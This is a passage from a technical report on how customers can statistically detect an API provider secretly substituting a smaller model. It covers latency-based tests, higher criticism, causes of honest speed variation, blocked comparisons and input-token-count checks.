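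n = ln(1 / miss probability) / (εq)

For 90% power the logarithm is 2.30, so with ε = 0.01 and q = 0.5 the customer needs 461 requests. At ε = 0.001 the customer needs 4,606, only ten times as many, because the required number scales with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

The saving depends on the sign being extremely rare in honest service. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over 461 requests, the sign can appear in no more than about one in 9,200 honest responses. A response three standard deviations faster than a normal baseline is too common, and would cause a false alarm in 46% of honest audits. A threshold of four standard deviations fixes this, but only 16% of substituted responses with δ = 3 are that fast. The customer then needs about 1,450 requests, roughly as many as the count requires.

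Response times may offer a better sign. A queue can delay the promised model's answer almost indefinitely, but there is a fairly sharp limit on how fast that answer can be, because the chip has to load the model's weights even when there is no queue. In the earlier single-H100 example, the 70-billion-parameter model needed at least 6.2 seconds for a 300-token answer, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed at least 0.7 seconds. Suppose the provider sends 1% of requests to the smaller model, and four-fifths of those answers arrive sooner than the larger model's minimum time, even with delays. Then 288 requests give a 90% chance of seeing at least one answer too fast for the larger model.

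It is hard to know whether an answer came too fast for the larger model to have produced it. An honest provider could lower that model's minimum time with speculative decoding, more chips, newer hardware or better software, and a cached prompt shortens the total time. Tokens bundled into one packet can also look impossibly fast, and a short answer finishes early on any model, so the customer should compare speeds per token over long answers. Even then, a record speed is evidence of substitution only if the hardware and serving method have stayed the same.

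A customer without those details can use the fastest response in the record as the minimum, but the record has to be long. If m past responses and n new ones all come from the same honest service, each is equally likely to be the fastest, so the chance that the fastest is a new one is n/(n + m). Keeping this chance at 5% requires 19 past responses for every new one, or about 5,500 for the 288 requests in the example.

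### The limit for any test

The average, the count and the single sign each work best for different combinations of ε and δ. Statisticians have worked out when no test of any kind can succeed. Ingster studied this problem for normal data in the 1990s, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) credits Ingster and Jin with deriving the answer independently.

They let the substitution become rarer as the sample grows, and describe its rate and size by two numbers, β and r:

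ε = n^(−β)  and  δ = √(2r ln n)

A larger β means rarer substitution. At β = 1/2, about √n requests in the sample are substituted, and at β = 1, about one is. The scale for δ is based on the most extreme of n honest responses, which is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the average. When r is below 1, a typical substituted response is therefore less extreme than the most extreme honest one.

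For β between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible when r exceeds the following boundary:

- β − 1/2, for β from 1/2 to 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β from 3/4 to 1

Above the boundary, the best test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both shrink to zero as n grows. Below it, the two chances add up to nearly 1 even for the best test, which is about the same as flagging at random.

With 10,000 requests, √(2 ln n) is 4.29, and the boundary gives these shifts:

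| β | Substitution rate ε | Expected substituted requests | Shift δ at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0040 | 40 | 1.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.0010 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.00025 | 2.5 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 4.29 |

When β is below 1/2, there are more than √n substituted requests, and even a shift that shrinks as the sample grows can be detected. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) writes the shift in this range as δ = n^s. For a substitute with the same spread as the claimed model, the condition for detection is s > β − 1/2, which is equivalent to εδ√n growing without limit. The ordinary test on the average is therefore enough. For example, at ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, β is 0.25 and the boundary shift is 0.1.

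In the rarer range, Donoho and Jin find that looking only at the most extreme response works as well as any test when β is 3/4 or more, but not when it is lower. At β = 0.6 in the table, this test would need a shift of 1.58 instead of 1.36. The plain average fails throughout this range, and Cai and Wu (2012) point out in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that most tests built on averages of powers of the data do too.

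### What the boundary means for 10,000 requests

The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, so a customer with 10,000 requests cannot use it as a sample-size formula. In the row with ε = 0.001, the boundary shift is √(2 × 0.25 × 9.21), or about 2.15, and the sample contains about ten substituted responses. If the customer flags the service when at least two responses are more than four standard deviations faster than average, the false-alarm rate is 4%, but the power at the boundary shift is only 13%. Power reaches 90% when the shift is about 3.65. The test on the average would need 1.9 million requests to detect a shift of 2.15.

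The gap can close very slowly. Donoho and Jin consider β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary, so detection is certain in the limit. They compare the excess of extreme responses, measured in standard deviations, with the level that chance variation typically reaches in a search over many possible lines. At a million observations, the excess is 1.64 and the chance level is 2.29. At ten billion, the excess rises to 2.29 and the chance level to 2.50.

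The boundary also changes if the substitute's response times vary more or less than the claimed model's. Cai, Jeng and Jin (2011), in *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, worked out this case. Let σ be the substitute's standard deviation as a multiple of the honest one. Then r has to exceed:

- (2 − σ²)(β − 1/2), if σ² is below 2 and β is at most 1 − σ²/4
- (1 − σ√(1 − β))² otherwise, or zero if the expression in the outer parentheses is negative

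For 10,000 requests and ε = 0.001, a substitute with half the honest spread raises the boundary shift from 2.15 to 2.84, and one with 1.5 times the spread lowers it to 1.07. At twice the spread the boundary reaches zero, because the erratic responses make the substitute detectable even if its average speed is the same. A small model on lightly loaded hardware may be both faster and steadier, and the steadiness makes a modest speedup harder to detect. Once the shift is well past the customer's line, steadiness makes detection easier, because fewer substituted responses fall short of the line. With δ = 4 and a line at 3, halving the substitute's spread raises q from 84% to 98%.

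The smallest detectable shift also depends on the shape of the honest distribution. Donoho and Jin also studied distributions with heavier tails than the normal, in which extreme honest responses are more common. For the double exponential, whose tails fall off as e^(−|x|), the detection boundary is r = 2(β − 1/2), with a shift of r ln n. For 10,000 requests and ε = 0.001, the shift is about 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.15 for the normal. A slower substitute may therefore be harder to detect than a faster one, because honest delays have a long slow tail but a sharp lower limit. Cai and Wu extend the theory to a broad class of baselines, but still treat the baseline as known. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) covers the harder case in which the auditor has only a sample from the baseline.

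### Higher criticism

The likelihood-ratio test requires the customer to know ε and δ, and the count requires a well-placed cutoff. Higher criticism avoids both requirements by trying many cutoffs and keeping the result that departs most from chance. The statistician John Tukey introduced the name in 1976 with a story about a young researcher who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

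Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, set out the calculation. For each response, the customer finds its p-value, which here is the probability that an honest response would be at least as fast. The customer then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calls the i-th smallest p(i). Each one gets a score:

HC(i) = √n × (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)))

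The score is the difference, in standard deviations, between the fraction of responses at least this fast, i/n, and the fraction expected from honest service, p(i). The higher criticism statistic is the largest score, usually over the smaller half of the p-values.

Suppose ten responses are faster than the baseline by 2.3, 2.1, 1.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.6, −1.0 and −1.5 standard deviations. With a normal baseline, the five fastest give:

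| i | Standard deviations faster | p(i) | i/n | HC(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.018 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.029 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.212 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.345 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The statistic is 5.1, reached at the third-fastest response. Three of the ten responses are at least 1.9 standard deviations fast, while an honest service would average 0.3 such responses in ten. Ten honest responses produce a statistic this high about 4% of the time, so a customer testing at the 5% level would flag the service. The average of the ten is 1.33 standard errors above the baseline, short of the 1.645 needed to flag the service in the first test, and no response is beyond three standard deviations.

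Most of that 4% comes from cases where one honest response happens to be extremely fast. The same problem affects large samples. In Donoho and Jin's simulations with 1,000 observations, the statistic must exceed 4.77 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 10.08 for a 1% rate. They recommend leaving out p-values smaller than 1/n, which lowers the thresholds to 3.17 and 3.95. These thresholds barely change with sample size. At 125,000 observations, the 5% threshold is 3.30.

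In the 2004 paper, Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary for normal data, without knowing ε or δ. They also simulated a million observations, of which 1,000 had a shift of 2.04. Over 100 repetitions, the statistic's values with and without the shifted observations were well separated. Other statistics reach the same boundary, including the Berk–Jones statistic, which measures the gap between i/n and p(i) differently. *Large-scale inference with block structure* reports that Berk–Jones seems to do better in finite samples.

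Higher criticism treats all p-values alike, which may waste information when some requests are more revealing than others. If the gaps between tokens vary independently, averaging the 299 gaps in a 300-token answer reduces the noise by a factor of 17, while averaging the nine gaps in a ten-token answer reduces it only threefold. *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) proves that the standard statistic can miss detectable mixtures in settings like this. The paper instead computes the statistic only on observations above a minimum size, repeats this for several minimums, and takes the largest value. For latency, that would mean testing all answers, then only those over 100 tokens, then only those over 300, with a flagging threshold that accounts for the repeated tests.

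### Which requests did the substitute answer?

A customer who has detected substitution may still be unable to tell which requests it affected. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 3 as before, the substitute is 90 times as likely as the claimed model to produce a response exactly three standard deviations faster than the baseline. But the claimed model answers 99 times as many requests, so the chance that such a response came from the substitute is only 48%. To be 95% sure, the customer would need a response about four standard deviations faster than the baseline, and only 16% of substituted responses are that fast.

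With δ = 1, a response three standard deviations fast has an 11% chance of being a substitute. A customer could collect 86,000 requests, find good evidence that about 1% were substituted, and still be unable to identify any of them with confidence. An estimate of ε might support a claim for a partial refund, but it would not show which answers to run again. Only a response faster than the claimed model's true minimum time identifies an individual request as substituted, and only if the customer has estimated that minimum correctly.

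## Why an unchanged model can change speed

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that honest response times follow one fixed, known distribution, but commercial services are much less stable. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025), Bian, Yan and colleagues sent the same prompts to several providers once an hour for five days in July 2025, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B on the host Together AI took between 6.5 and 450 seconds. On one of those days, it answered faster than the 70-billion-parameter version on the same host.

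Other models were steadier. The standard deviation was 3.7% of the average for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. By the formula for the test on the average, detecting a substitute that was 20% faster on every request would take one request for Gemini, 29 for GPT-4o and about 390 for Llama. These numbers are too low if the variation comes in long slow or fast spells, which several ordinary causes of delay produce.

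### Queues and batches

Other customers' requests can delay both the first token and the tokens after it. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports experiments in which higher load raised the time per token from 27–30 milliseconds to 42–70. The longest wait for a first token was 17.5 seconds when many requests arrived in a burst, compared with 2.4 seconds at low load.

However, load does not always slow decode. In baseline tests for *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B averaged 163 milliseconds per token at every load, while the time to first token rose as requests queued. That server's scheduler, which chooses the next requests to process, behaved this way by default.

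The bottleneck may be the server's CPU rather than the AI chip. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) finds that splitting other customers' long prompts into tokens can occupy the CPU and delay the first token of an unrelated request. Adding CPU cores reduced the delay.

Two honest hosts can also differ in speed under the same load. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one H100 with two common serving programs, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. With one request at a time, the median time to first token was 42 milliseconds on vLLM and 52 on TensorRT-LLM. With 32 simultaneous requests, it was 759 milliseconds on vLLM and 319 on TensorRT-LLM. A host that switched from vLLM to TensorRT-LLM would look slightly slower at quiet times and more than twice as fast at busy ones.

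When requests arrived steadily at 16 per second, TensorRT-LLM's response times split into two groups. The median was 29 milliseconds, but about 10% of requests took around 200 milliseconds, probably because of how the scheduler forms batches. A customer could easily mistake this pattern for a slower substitute model answering those requests.

### Cached prompts

Prompt caching saves prefill time only when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. In tests by Shewale and colleagues where prompts shared their first 8,192 tokens, caching cut the median time to first token from 345 to 53 milliseconds on vLLM and from 306 to 58 milliseconds on TensorRT-LLM.

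These savings mostly disappear when the cache is too small. Shewale and colleagues repeated the test with a 32-billion-parameter model, which leaves less memory for stored results. When the shared beginnings needed 0.4 times the available space, vLLM found 89% of input tokens in the cache, and the median time to first token was 0.09 seconds. At 13 times the available space, it found only 6%, and the median rose to 1.42 seconds. A customer who always sends the same instructions could therefore get slower responses because other customers' prompts have filled the cache.

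Prompt caching can also let one customer's prompt speed up a matching prompt from an unrelated customer. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and at seven of those the speedup occurred across customers. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the findings.

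The time saved by caching varies, so the customer cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of milliseconds to each cached request. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time saved grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and is smaller on the H100 than on the older A100. Under heavy load, cached and uncached requests took almost equally long, because most of the delay was time spent waiting in the queue.

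### Hardware, region and provider

The open model gpt-oss-120b runs at very different speeds on different hosts. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed speeds from 33 tokens per second at CoreWeave to 1,851 at Cerebras, which makes its own chips. The time to first token ranged from 0.26 to 1.46 seconds.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compares the accuracy of each host's model with that of a copy it runs itself. CoreWeave and SambaNova both reached 98% of the reference accuracy, but SambaNova was over 20 times as fast. Their matching accuracy makes it unlikely that SambaNova's speed comes from substituting a much smaller model, though it does not prove that the two hosts run identical weights.

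Newer chips can also have a large effect. SemiAnalysis reports a peak throughput of 44,999 tokens per second on AMD's MI355X (*Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X*) and 11,449 on the older MI300X (*Running gpt-oss-120b on MI300X*). These figures are totals across all the requests a chip handles at once, so each customer's answer does not necessarily arrive four times as fast. But the extra capacity can let a host shorten its queues or run smaller batches.

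*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) studies open models at commercial hosts in the last quarter of 2025, using request logs and measurements from AI Ping, a service that routes requests among 29 providers. For many popular models, hosts' prices were within 5% of the developer's own, but speeds varied much more. Across about a million requests for DeepSeek-V3.2, routing through AI Ping produced tokens about 90% faster on average than sending requests directly to DeepSeek.

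The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some providers to nearly 5% at others. Li and colleagues do not say what they count as slow, and they publish charts of time to first token and throughput without the underlying medians. They disclose as a potential conflict of interest that several of them work for the company behind AI Ping. That company benefits from a finding that customers gain from routing.

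They also did not verify which weights each provider ran, so some of the spread could come from quantization or substitution. An auditor who attributed all of it to normal variation in an unchanged model would set the threshold for an accusation too high. Experiments on a single known server, such as those by Shewale and colleagues, show more reliably how much an unchanged model's speed can vary.

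Li and colleagues compared the first week after a provider listed a model with the last week of the study. They found that several models produced their first token sooner in the last week, while throughput held steady or improved. Request volume was lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. Beijing time and highest between 3 and 4 p.m.

Region mainly affects the time to first token. The *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report* covers Amazon's model-hosting service on June 30 and July 1, 2026. For five models available in all 15 regions tested, the average time to first token ranged from 1.49 seconds in London to 1.96 in Singapore. Throughput was almost the same everywhere, at 139 to 146 tokens per second.

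Customers can also pay for faster responses from the same model. Bian and colleagues found that OpenAI's priority service cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds, so a record that mixes both service levels would contain two response-time distributions from the same model.

### Chunks, retries and long answers

Inter-token time can be meaningless when a provider bundles several tokens into one piece. In the *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report*, 288 of the 327 successful calls to Llama 3.1 405B were "buffered", which usually means the whole answer arrived in one or two pieces. On average, the first piece arrived after 9.29 seconds and the last after 9.37. The report lists an inter-token time of 2.1 milliseconds for this model, which is even less than the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. A customer who relied on this figure would suspect that the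 provider had substituted a much smaller model.

Failed requests can make recorded latency too high or too low. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports failure rates ranging from 0% at several providers to 31.6% at one. Many client programs resend failed requests automatically. If the program times the whole call, the recorded latency includes the failed attempt and the pause before the next one. Li and colleagues also found providers that returned an error message or an empty answer with the status code for success. A program that checks only the code would record an extremely fast answer, which is the signal used to detect fast substitutes.

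Total time also depends heavily on the length of the answer. In the Bedrock measurements, the first token took 1.62 seconds to arrive for both a simple greeting and a request for a long technical explanation, but the full answers took 1.84 and 13.22 seconds respectively. If a customer's users start asking for shorter answers, the average total time falls without any change at the provider.

### How unstable conditions weaken a test

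Busy periods last longer than one request, so consecutive response times tend to be similar. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) relies on this similarity to predict the latency of a batch of requests from that of the previous batch on the same server. Because of this similarity, each new request adds less information to a substitution test than it would if response times were independent.

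Let φ be the correlation between consecutive response times, and suppose the correlation falls to φ² between requests two apart, φ³ between requests three apart, and so on. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent requests by a factor of 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …, which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The effective sample size is therefore:

effective n = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

At φ = 0.8, the effective sample size is a ninth of n, so a test that needed 860 independent requests now needs about 7,700. A customer who ignores the correlation also underestimates the standard deviation of the average by a factor of three, which raises an intended false-alarm rate of 5% to 29%.

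Spacing requests out recovers most of the loss. If φ is 0.8 between requests a minute apart, it is about 0.33 between requests five minutes apart. Over the same period, the customer sends a fifth as many requests but keeps 91% of the effective sample.

The baseline has its own error. If the customer estimates it from m independent requests, the variance of the difference between the new average and the baseline is:

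σ²/n + σ²/m

where σ is the standard deviation of a single response time. With equal samples, the 860 requests become about 1,720 from each source. A short baseline can make the target unreachable. With m = 1,000, the customer needs about 6,000 new requests to detect the same shift with 90% power. With m = 500, no number of new requests is enough.

Drift is harder to overcome because it does not average out. Suppose the service might have become up to b standard deviations faster or slower since the customer recorded the baseline, even without a substitution. Any observed speedup smaller than b could then be drift, so the customer cannot detect an average shift εδ smaller than b, however many requests they send. If drift slows the service by b during the substitution, the shift must exceed 2b to be detected. If a substitute is one standard deviation faster on 10% of requests, a drift of 0.1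 standard deviations is enough to hide it completely.

Drift also causes false positives in the test that counts very fast responses. In the earlier example with 1,500 requests, a substitute that handled 1% of them and was three standard deviations faster raised the expected number of responses beyond the line from two to 9.5. If the service becomes half a standard deviation faster without any substitution, the expected number rises to 9.3, so the two cases are practically indistinguishable by the count.

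### Comparing services at the same time

The best defense is to replace the old baseline with fresh measurements from a reference endpoint. The customer sends requests to the suspect service and the reference at almost the same time, in random order, so that changes affecting both services cancel out. Gu and colleagues' audit of API caching is a useful example. They randomized the order of requests that should and should not benefit from caching, fixed the prompt length at 5,000 tokens, limited answers to one token, and collected 250 timings for each type of request. They reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸. Their task was easier than detecting substitution because both types of request went to the same API.

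A test for substitution needs answers long enough to measure decode speed. The customer could time every answer from its first to its 200th token, using prompts that reliably produce at least that many. Starting each prompt with a different random string prevents cache hits, but it may help a dishonest provider recognize the test. The customer should also record the region, the service tier, the number of cached tokens, the number of chunks in each stream, and the time of each attempt, including failed ones.

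The customer then divides the measurements into blocks of, say, ten minutes and compares the suspect with the reference only within each block. The blocks should cover every hour of the day and every day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average scores. One possible explanation they mention, but did not test, is that providers route requests to quantized models when demand is high. An audit that ran only at night would miss this kind of substitution.

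To check whether the remaining difference could be due to chance, the customer can use the shuffling method that Gao and colleagues applied to text, but shuffle the labels "suspect" and "reference" only within each block. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, that produce a difference at least as large as the original's. The test does not assume that response times are normally distributed, and it allows some blocks to be much slower than others.

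A test that shuffles labels within blocks assumes that an honest suspect and the reference have the same distribution within each block. Two honest hosts with separate queues can violate this assumption, since one may be busy while the other is quiet. In that case, the customer can treat each block's difference as a single observation and swap the labels of whole blocks. The sample size is then the number of blocks rather than requests.

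Repeated testing needs a correction too. A customer who runs a separate test at the 5% level every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Dividing the 5% level by 30 fixes this, but each daily test then needs about twice as many requests for the same power.

### A false accusation and how blocking prevents it

Suppose a customer buys a model through a gateway and compares it with the host that the gateway claims to use. The gateway is honest, so both sets of requests reach the same servers. The customer's overnight jobs use the gateway, but most of the direct requests to the host go out in the afternoon. These invented figures are average times in seconds from the first to the 200th token:

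| Time of day | Gateway requests | Gateway average | Host requests | Host average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 80 | 4.05 | 20 | 4.00 |
| Morning | 50 | 5.02 | 50 | 5.10 |
| Afternoon | 20 | 6.10 | 80 | 6.02 |
| Evening | 50 | 5.00 | 50 | 5.05 |
| All requests | 200 | 4.74 | 200 | 5.35 |

Assume that response times within each period are independent and have a standard deviation of one second. The naive test compares the figures in the bottom row, where the gateway appears 0.61 seconds faster, with a standard error of 0.12. Because this difference is about five standard errors from zero, the customer concludes that the gateway is serving a smaller model.

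The blocked test compares the gateway and the host within each period. It weights each difference by the product of the two request counts divided by their sum, which gives weights of 16, 25, 16 and 25. The gateway is now only 0.014 seconds faster, with a standard error of 0.11. About 45% of shuffles would produce a difference at least that large, so this result gives the customer no reason to accuse the gateway.

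Passing this test is weak evidence that the gateway did not substitute models. If the gateway had sent 10% of requests to a model one second faster, the blocked test would have detected the substitution only about 23% of the time.

### Using ranks when the baseline is unknown

Higher criticism requires a p-value for each response, which normally requires a known baseline. With a reference endpoint, the customer can compare each suspect response with m reference responses from the same block. If k of them are at least as fast, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). With 20 reference responses, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, so finding rare, extremely fast responses requires a large reference sample. Because the p-values share reference responses, they are not independent, and the customer should set the threshold by shuffling the suspect and reference labels.

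A customer with many similar streams of requests can compare each one with the others. *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials* (Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro, 2023) develops a version of higher criticism for this kind of data. Suppose a company has 100 API keys and sends the same type of request through each key every hour for 50 hours. It ranks the 100 response times in each hour, giving the fastest rank 100, and averages each key's ranks over the 50 hours. If a busy hour slows every key equally, the ranks do not change.

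For an honest key, the average rank should be near 50.5, with a standard deviation of about 4.1. The test counts how many keys exceed various cutoffs and compares each count with its expected value:

max over q of (N(q) − n·p(q)) / √(n·p(q)(1 − p(q)))

Here n is the number of keys, N(q) is the number whose average rank is at least √(2q ln n) standard deviations above the middle, and p(q) is the chance that an honest key's average rank is that high. The cutoffs go up to q = 2, which is 4.3 standard deviations for 100 keys. If all keys are honest, every ordering within an hour is equally likely, whatever the distribution of response times, so the company can find p(q) and the alarm threshold by simulating random rankings.

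Suppose the provider always uses a substitute for one key, and the substitute is one standard deviation faster. If response times are normally distributed, that key is faster than a key without substitution 76% of the time. Its average rank is about 76, more than six standard deviations above the middle. If the substitute answers only 10% of that key's requests, the average rank is about 53, which would not stand out.

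The test also cannot detect a provider that substitutes at the same rate for every key, because no key stands out. It can raise false alarms if keys that receive the correct model differ consistently in speed, for example because some are used from a more distant region. The company should therefore rank only keys used under the same conditions. Stoepker and colleagues also assume independent observations, an assumption that would fail for a key whose requests keep going to the same slow server.

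### Detecting when some streams change

The company may also want to know when a substitution began. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, combine a running test on each stream with higher criticism across streams. One of their running tests, CUSUM, keeps a score that rises after unusually fast responses:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + μ(x(t) − μ/2))

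x(t) is the number of standard deviations by which the latest response is faster than the baseline, and μ is the shift the company expects. Honest responses lower the score on average, while responses from a faster substitute raise it. If the company does not know what shift to expect, it can use a generalized likelihood ratio test, which searches over possible starting times for the largest standardized change.

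At each step, the company converts every stream's score into a p-value and calculates the higher criticism statistic across all streams. When the statistic passes a threshold, the company raises an alarm and marks the streams whose p-values are at or below the cutoff that produced the largest statistic.

Gong and colleagues prove that, as the number of streams grows, this method matches the shortest detection delay possible with these running tests. That delay is the boundary value of r from the sparse-mixture theory divided by the value of r for a single observation, rounded up. If about six of 1,000 streams shift by half a standard deviation, the delay is 14 observations per stream. If a substitute one standard deviation faster answers only 10% of requests in those six streams, the average shift is 0.1 standard deviations and the delay rises to about 350 observations per stream.

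The proof applies to monitoring periods that are short relative to the logarithm of the number of streams, so a company that monitors for months would have to set its threshold by simulation. The method also assumes independent streams and a known distribution before the change, so a drop in traffic that speeds up every stream could set off a false alarm. Subtracting the median response time across streams would prevent this but would also hide a substitution that affects all streams equally.

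### When the hardware might have changed too

None of these methods can separate a change of model from a change of hardware if the reference runs on different equipment. In the simplest case, the two effects multiply, so their logarithms add:

log(suspect time / reference time) = model effect + hardware effect

If the suspect endpoint's inter-token time is half the reference's, the provider may be running a model half the size on the same chips, or the promised model on chips with twice the memory bandwidth. Timing more requests gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of model size and hardware, but does not separate the two. Measuring prefill and decode separately does not separate them either, because the two stages have different hardware limits, so the extra measurement adds another unknown.

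Testing other models at the same provider can help distinguish an upgrade from a substitution. If they all become twice as fast on the same day, a hardware or software upgrade is more likely than the provider replacing every model at once. If only one becomes faster, the provider may have replaced that model or moved it to better chips. To tell which, the customer needs reliable information about the hardware that doesn't come from response times.

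## What input-token counts reveal

The input-token count in a usage record depends on the text and on the software that prepares it for the model. Queues, hardware and distance don't affect it. For example, a faster chip can make a large model respond as quickly as a small one, but it doesn't change the count. Customers can often work out what the count should be because they wrote most of the text.

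### What the provider counts

Before a model reads a message, the serving software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The provider may also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. The provider reports the number of tokens in all of this:

reported input tokens = T(template and added text) + T(customer's text)

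T is the number of tokens the tokenizer produces from a text. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) gives three conditions for this sum to be exact. The tokenizer must always split the same text the same way, the provider must report the total truthfully, and the template must end with a fixed marker so that no token spans the boundary between the template and the customer's text.

If two endpoints use the same tokenizer and each adds a fixed text, their input-token counts differ by the same amount for every message. If the difference varies between messages, the tokenizers differ, one endpoint adds a varying amount of text, or one reports false counts.

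These invented figures show both patterns. The expected counts come from running the claimed model's tokenizer and official template on the customer's own computer.

| Message | Expected count | Endpoint A | Surplus | Endpoint B | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line question | 15 | 40 | +25 | 18 | +3 |
| English paragraph | 120 | 145 | +25 | 126 | +6 |
| Chinese paragraph | 160 | 185 | +25 | 149 | −11 |
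| Computer program | 210 | 235 | +25 | 231 | +21 |

Endpoint A probably uses the claimed model's tokenizer and puts the same 25 tokens before every message. No fixed prefix could produce Endpoint B's counts, so Endpoint B probably uses a different tokenizer and therefore runs a different model.

### Why short messages mislead

A customer who sent only the one-line question would see 3 extra tokens at Endpoint B and might attribute them to a slightly different template. Different tokenizers can produce similar counts for the same text. *AlienLM* (2026), a paper about hiding text from API providers, reports that the same 10,000 texts average 618 tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer, 1.4% more with Qwen 2.5's and 4.4% more with Gemma 2's. At those rates, a 15-token message would differ by less than one token on average, and a 600-token message by about 9 tokens with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer or 26 with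 Gemma 2's.

Xi ran into this problem when trying to identify Ox Alpha, a model that an unnamed developer released on OpenRouter in August 2026. On each of three short prompts, Ox Alpha's input-token count was 75 tokens higher than that of Step 3.7 Flash, an unrelated model. Two other unrelated models also showed constant or nearly constant differences. Over a set of 20 prompts, the difference from Step 3.7 Flash ranged from 69 to 77 tokens, and the differences from the other two models were no longer nearly constant either. Only the difference from two GLM models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, stayed at exactly 75.

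Zhipu AI revealed three days later that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi then sent some of the same prompts to the public version, which reported 27 tokens for a short question and 122 for a long English text. Ox Alpha had reported 102 and 197, so it had apparently been adding a 75-token prefix to every message.

The input-token counts identified the model family but not the specific model. Ox Alpha's counts also differed from GLM-5.2's by a constant 75 tokens, so Xi needed the published context window and other settings to narrow the answer to the GLM-5.3 line.

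### Finding the expected count

For an open model, the auditor can download the tokenizer and official template and count the tokens locally. For a closed model, the developer may offer a counting service. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a free one, which counts 14 tokens in a request to Claude Opus 5.5 with the instruction "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude". An auditor can also compare an endpoint's count with those from other endpoints for the same model.

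*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used locally computed token counts to scan 75 OpenRouter endpoints serving open models and found that 33 (44%) deviated from the official template. The scan used two messages, a single character and a 20-token passage, each sent three times. Such short messages can reveal a prefix but are poor at revealing a different tokenizer.

Few of the deviations seem to come from hidden instructions. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus, and for five of those it was a single token. Other endpoints reported fewer tokens than expected, or different totals for identical requests. The largest constant surplus was 25 tokens, on Llama 3.2 3B. Meta's official template for that model inserts lines with the date, which Wang and colleagues left out of their expected count because providers may legitimately omit them. Those lines and the markers around them take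 about 25 tokens, so this provider may have used Meta's full template.

Developers' own models can have much larger surpluses. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent "What is today's date?" to dozens of models through OpenRouter, without a system prompt. The question was counted as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. A different tokenizer could not add 1,235 tokens to a one-line question, and the surplus was the same on every message Parikh sent. From the second request on, 1,152 of the tokens came from the cache, which means each request began with the same text.

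xAI, which develops Grok, explains in its billing FAQ that its service adds predefined tokens to each request and includes them in the count. It doesn't give a number there, and Parikh could not rule out that OpenRouter had added some of the text. Either way, an auditor who expected about 12 tokens from a reseller of Grok 4.7 would suspect an honest one. The auditor should take the expected count from the developer's API.

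A normal input count does not rule out hidden instructions, because some added information does not appear in it. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date both times Parikh asked, although the question counted as only 11 input tokens. The count was also 11 on GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models, which did not give the correct date. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave it with a count of 12. Unbilled text or another channel must have supplied the date to the five models that answered correctly. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Token counting* stated that Anthropic might add tokens automatically and would not bill for them.

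### How added prompts cause false accusations

Text added to the prompt can make an endpoint fail a test based on its answers even when it serves the advertised model. Wang and colleagues showed this with five open models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They compared each model with itself, changing only the system prompt, so any rejection was a false alarm. The added prompt was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens.

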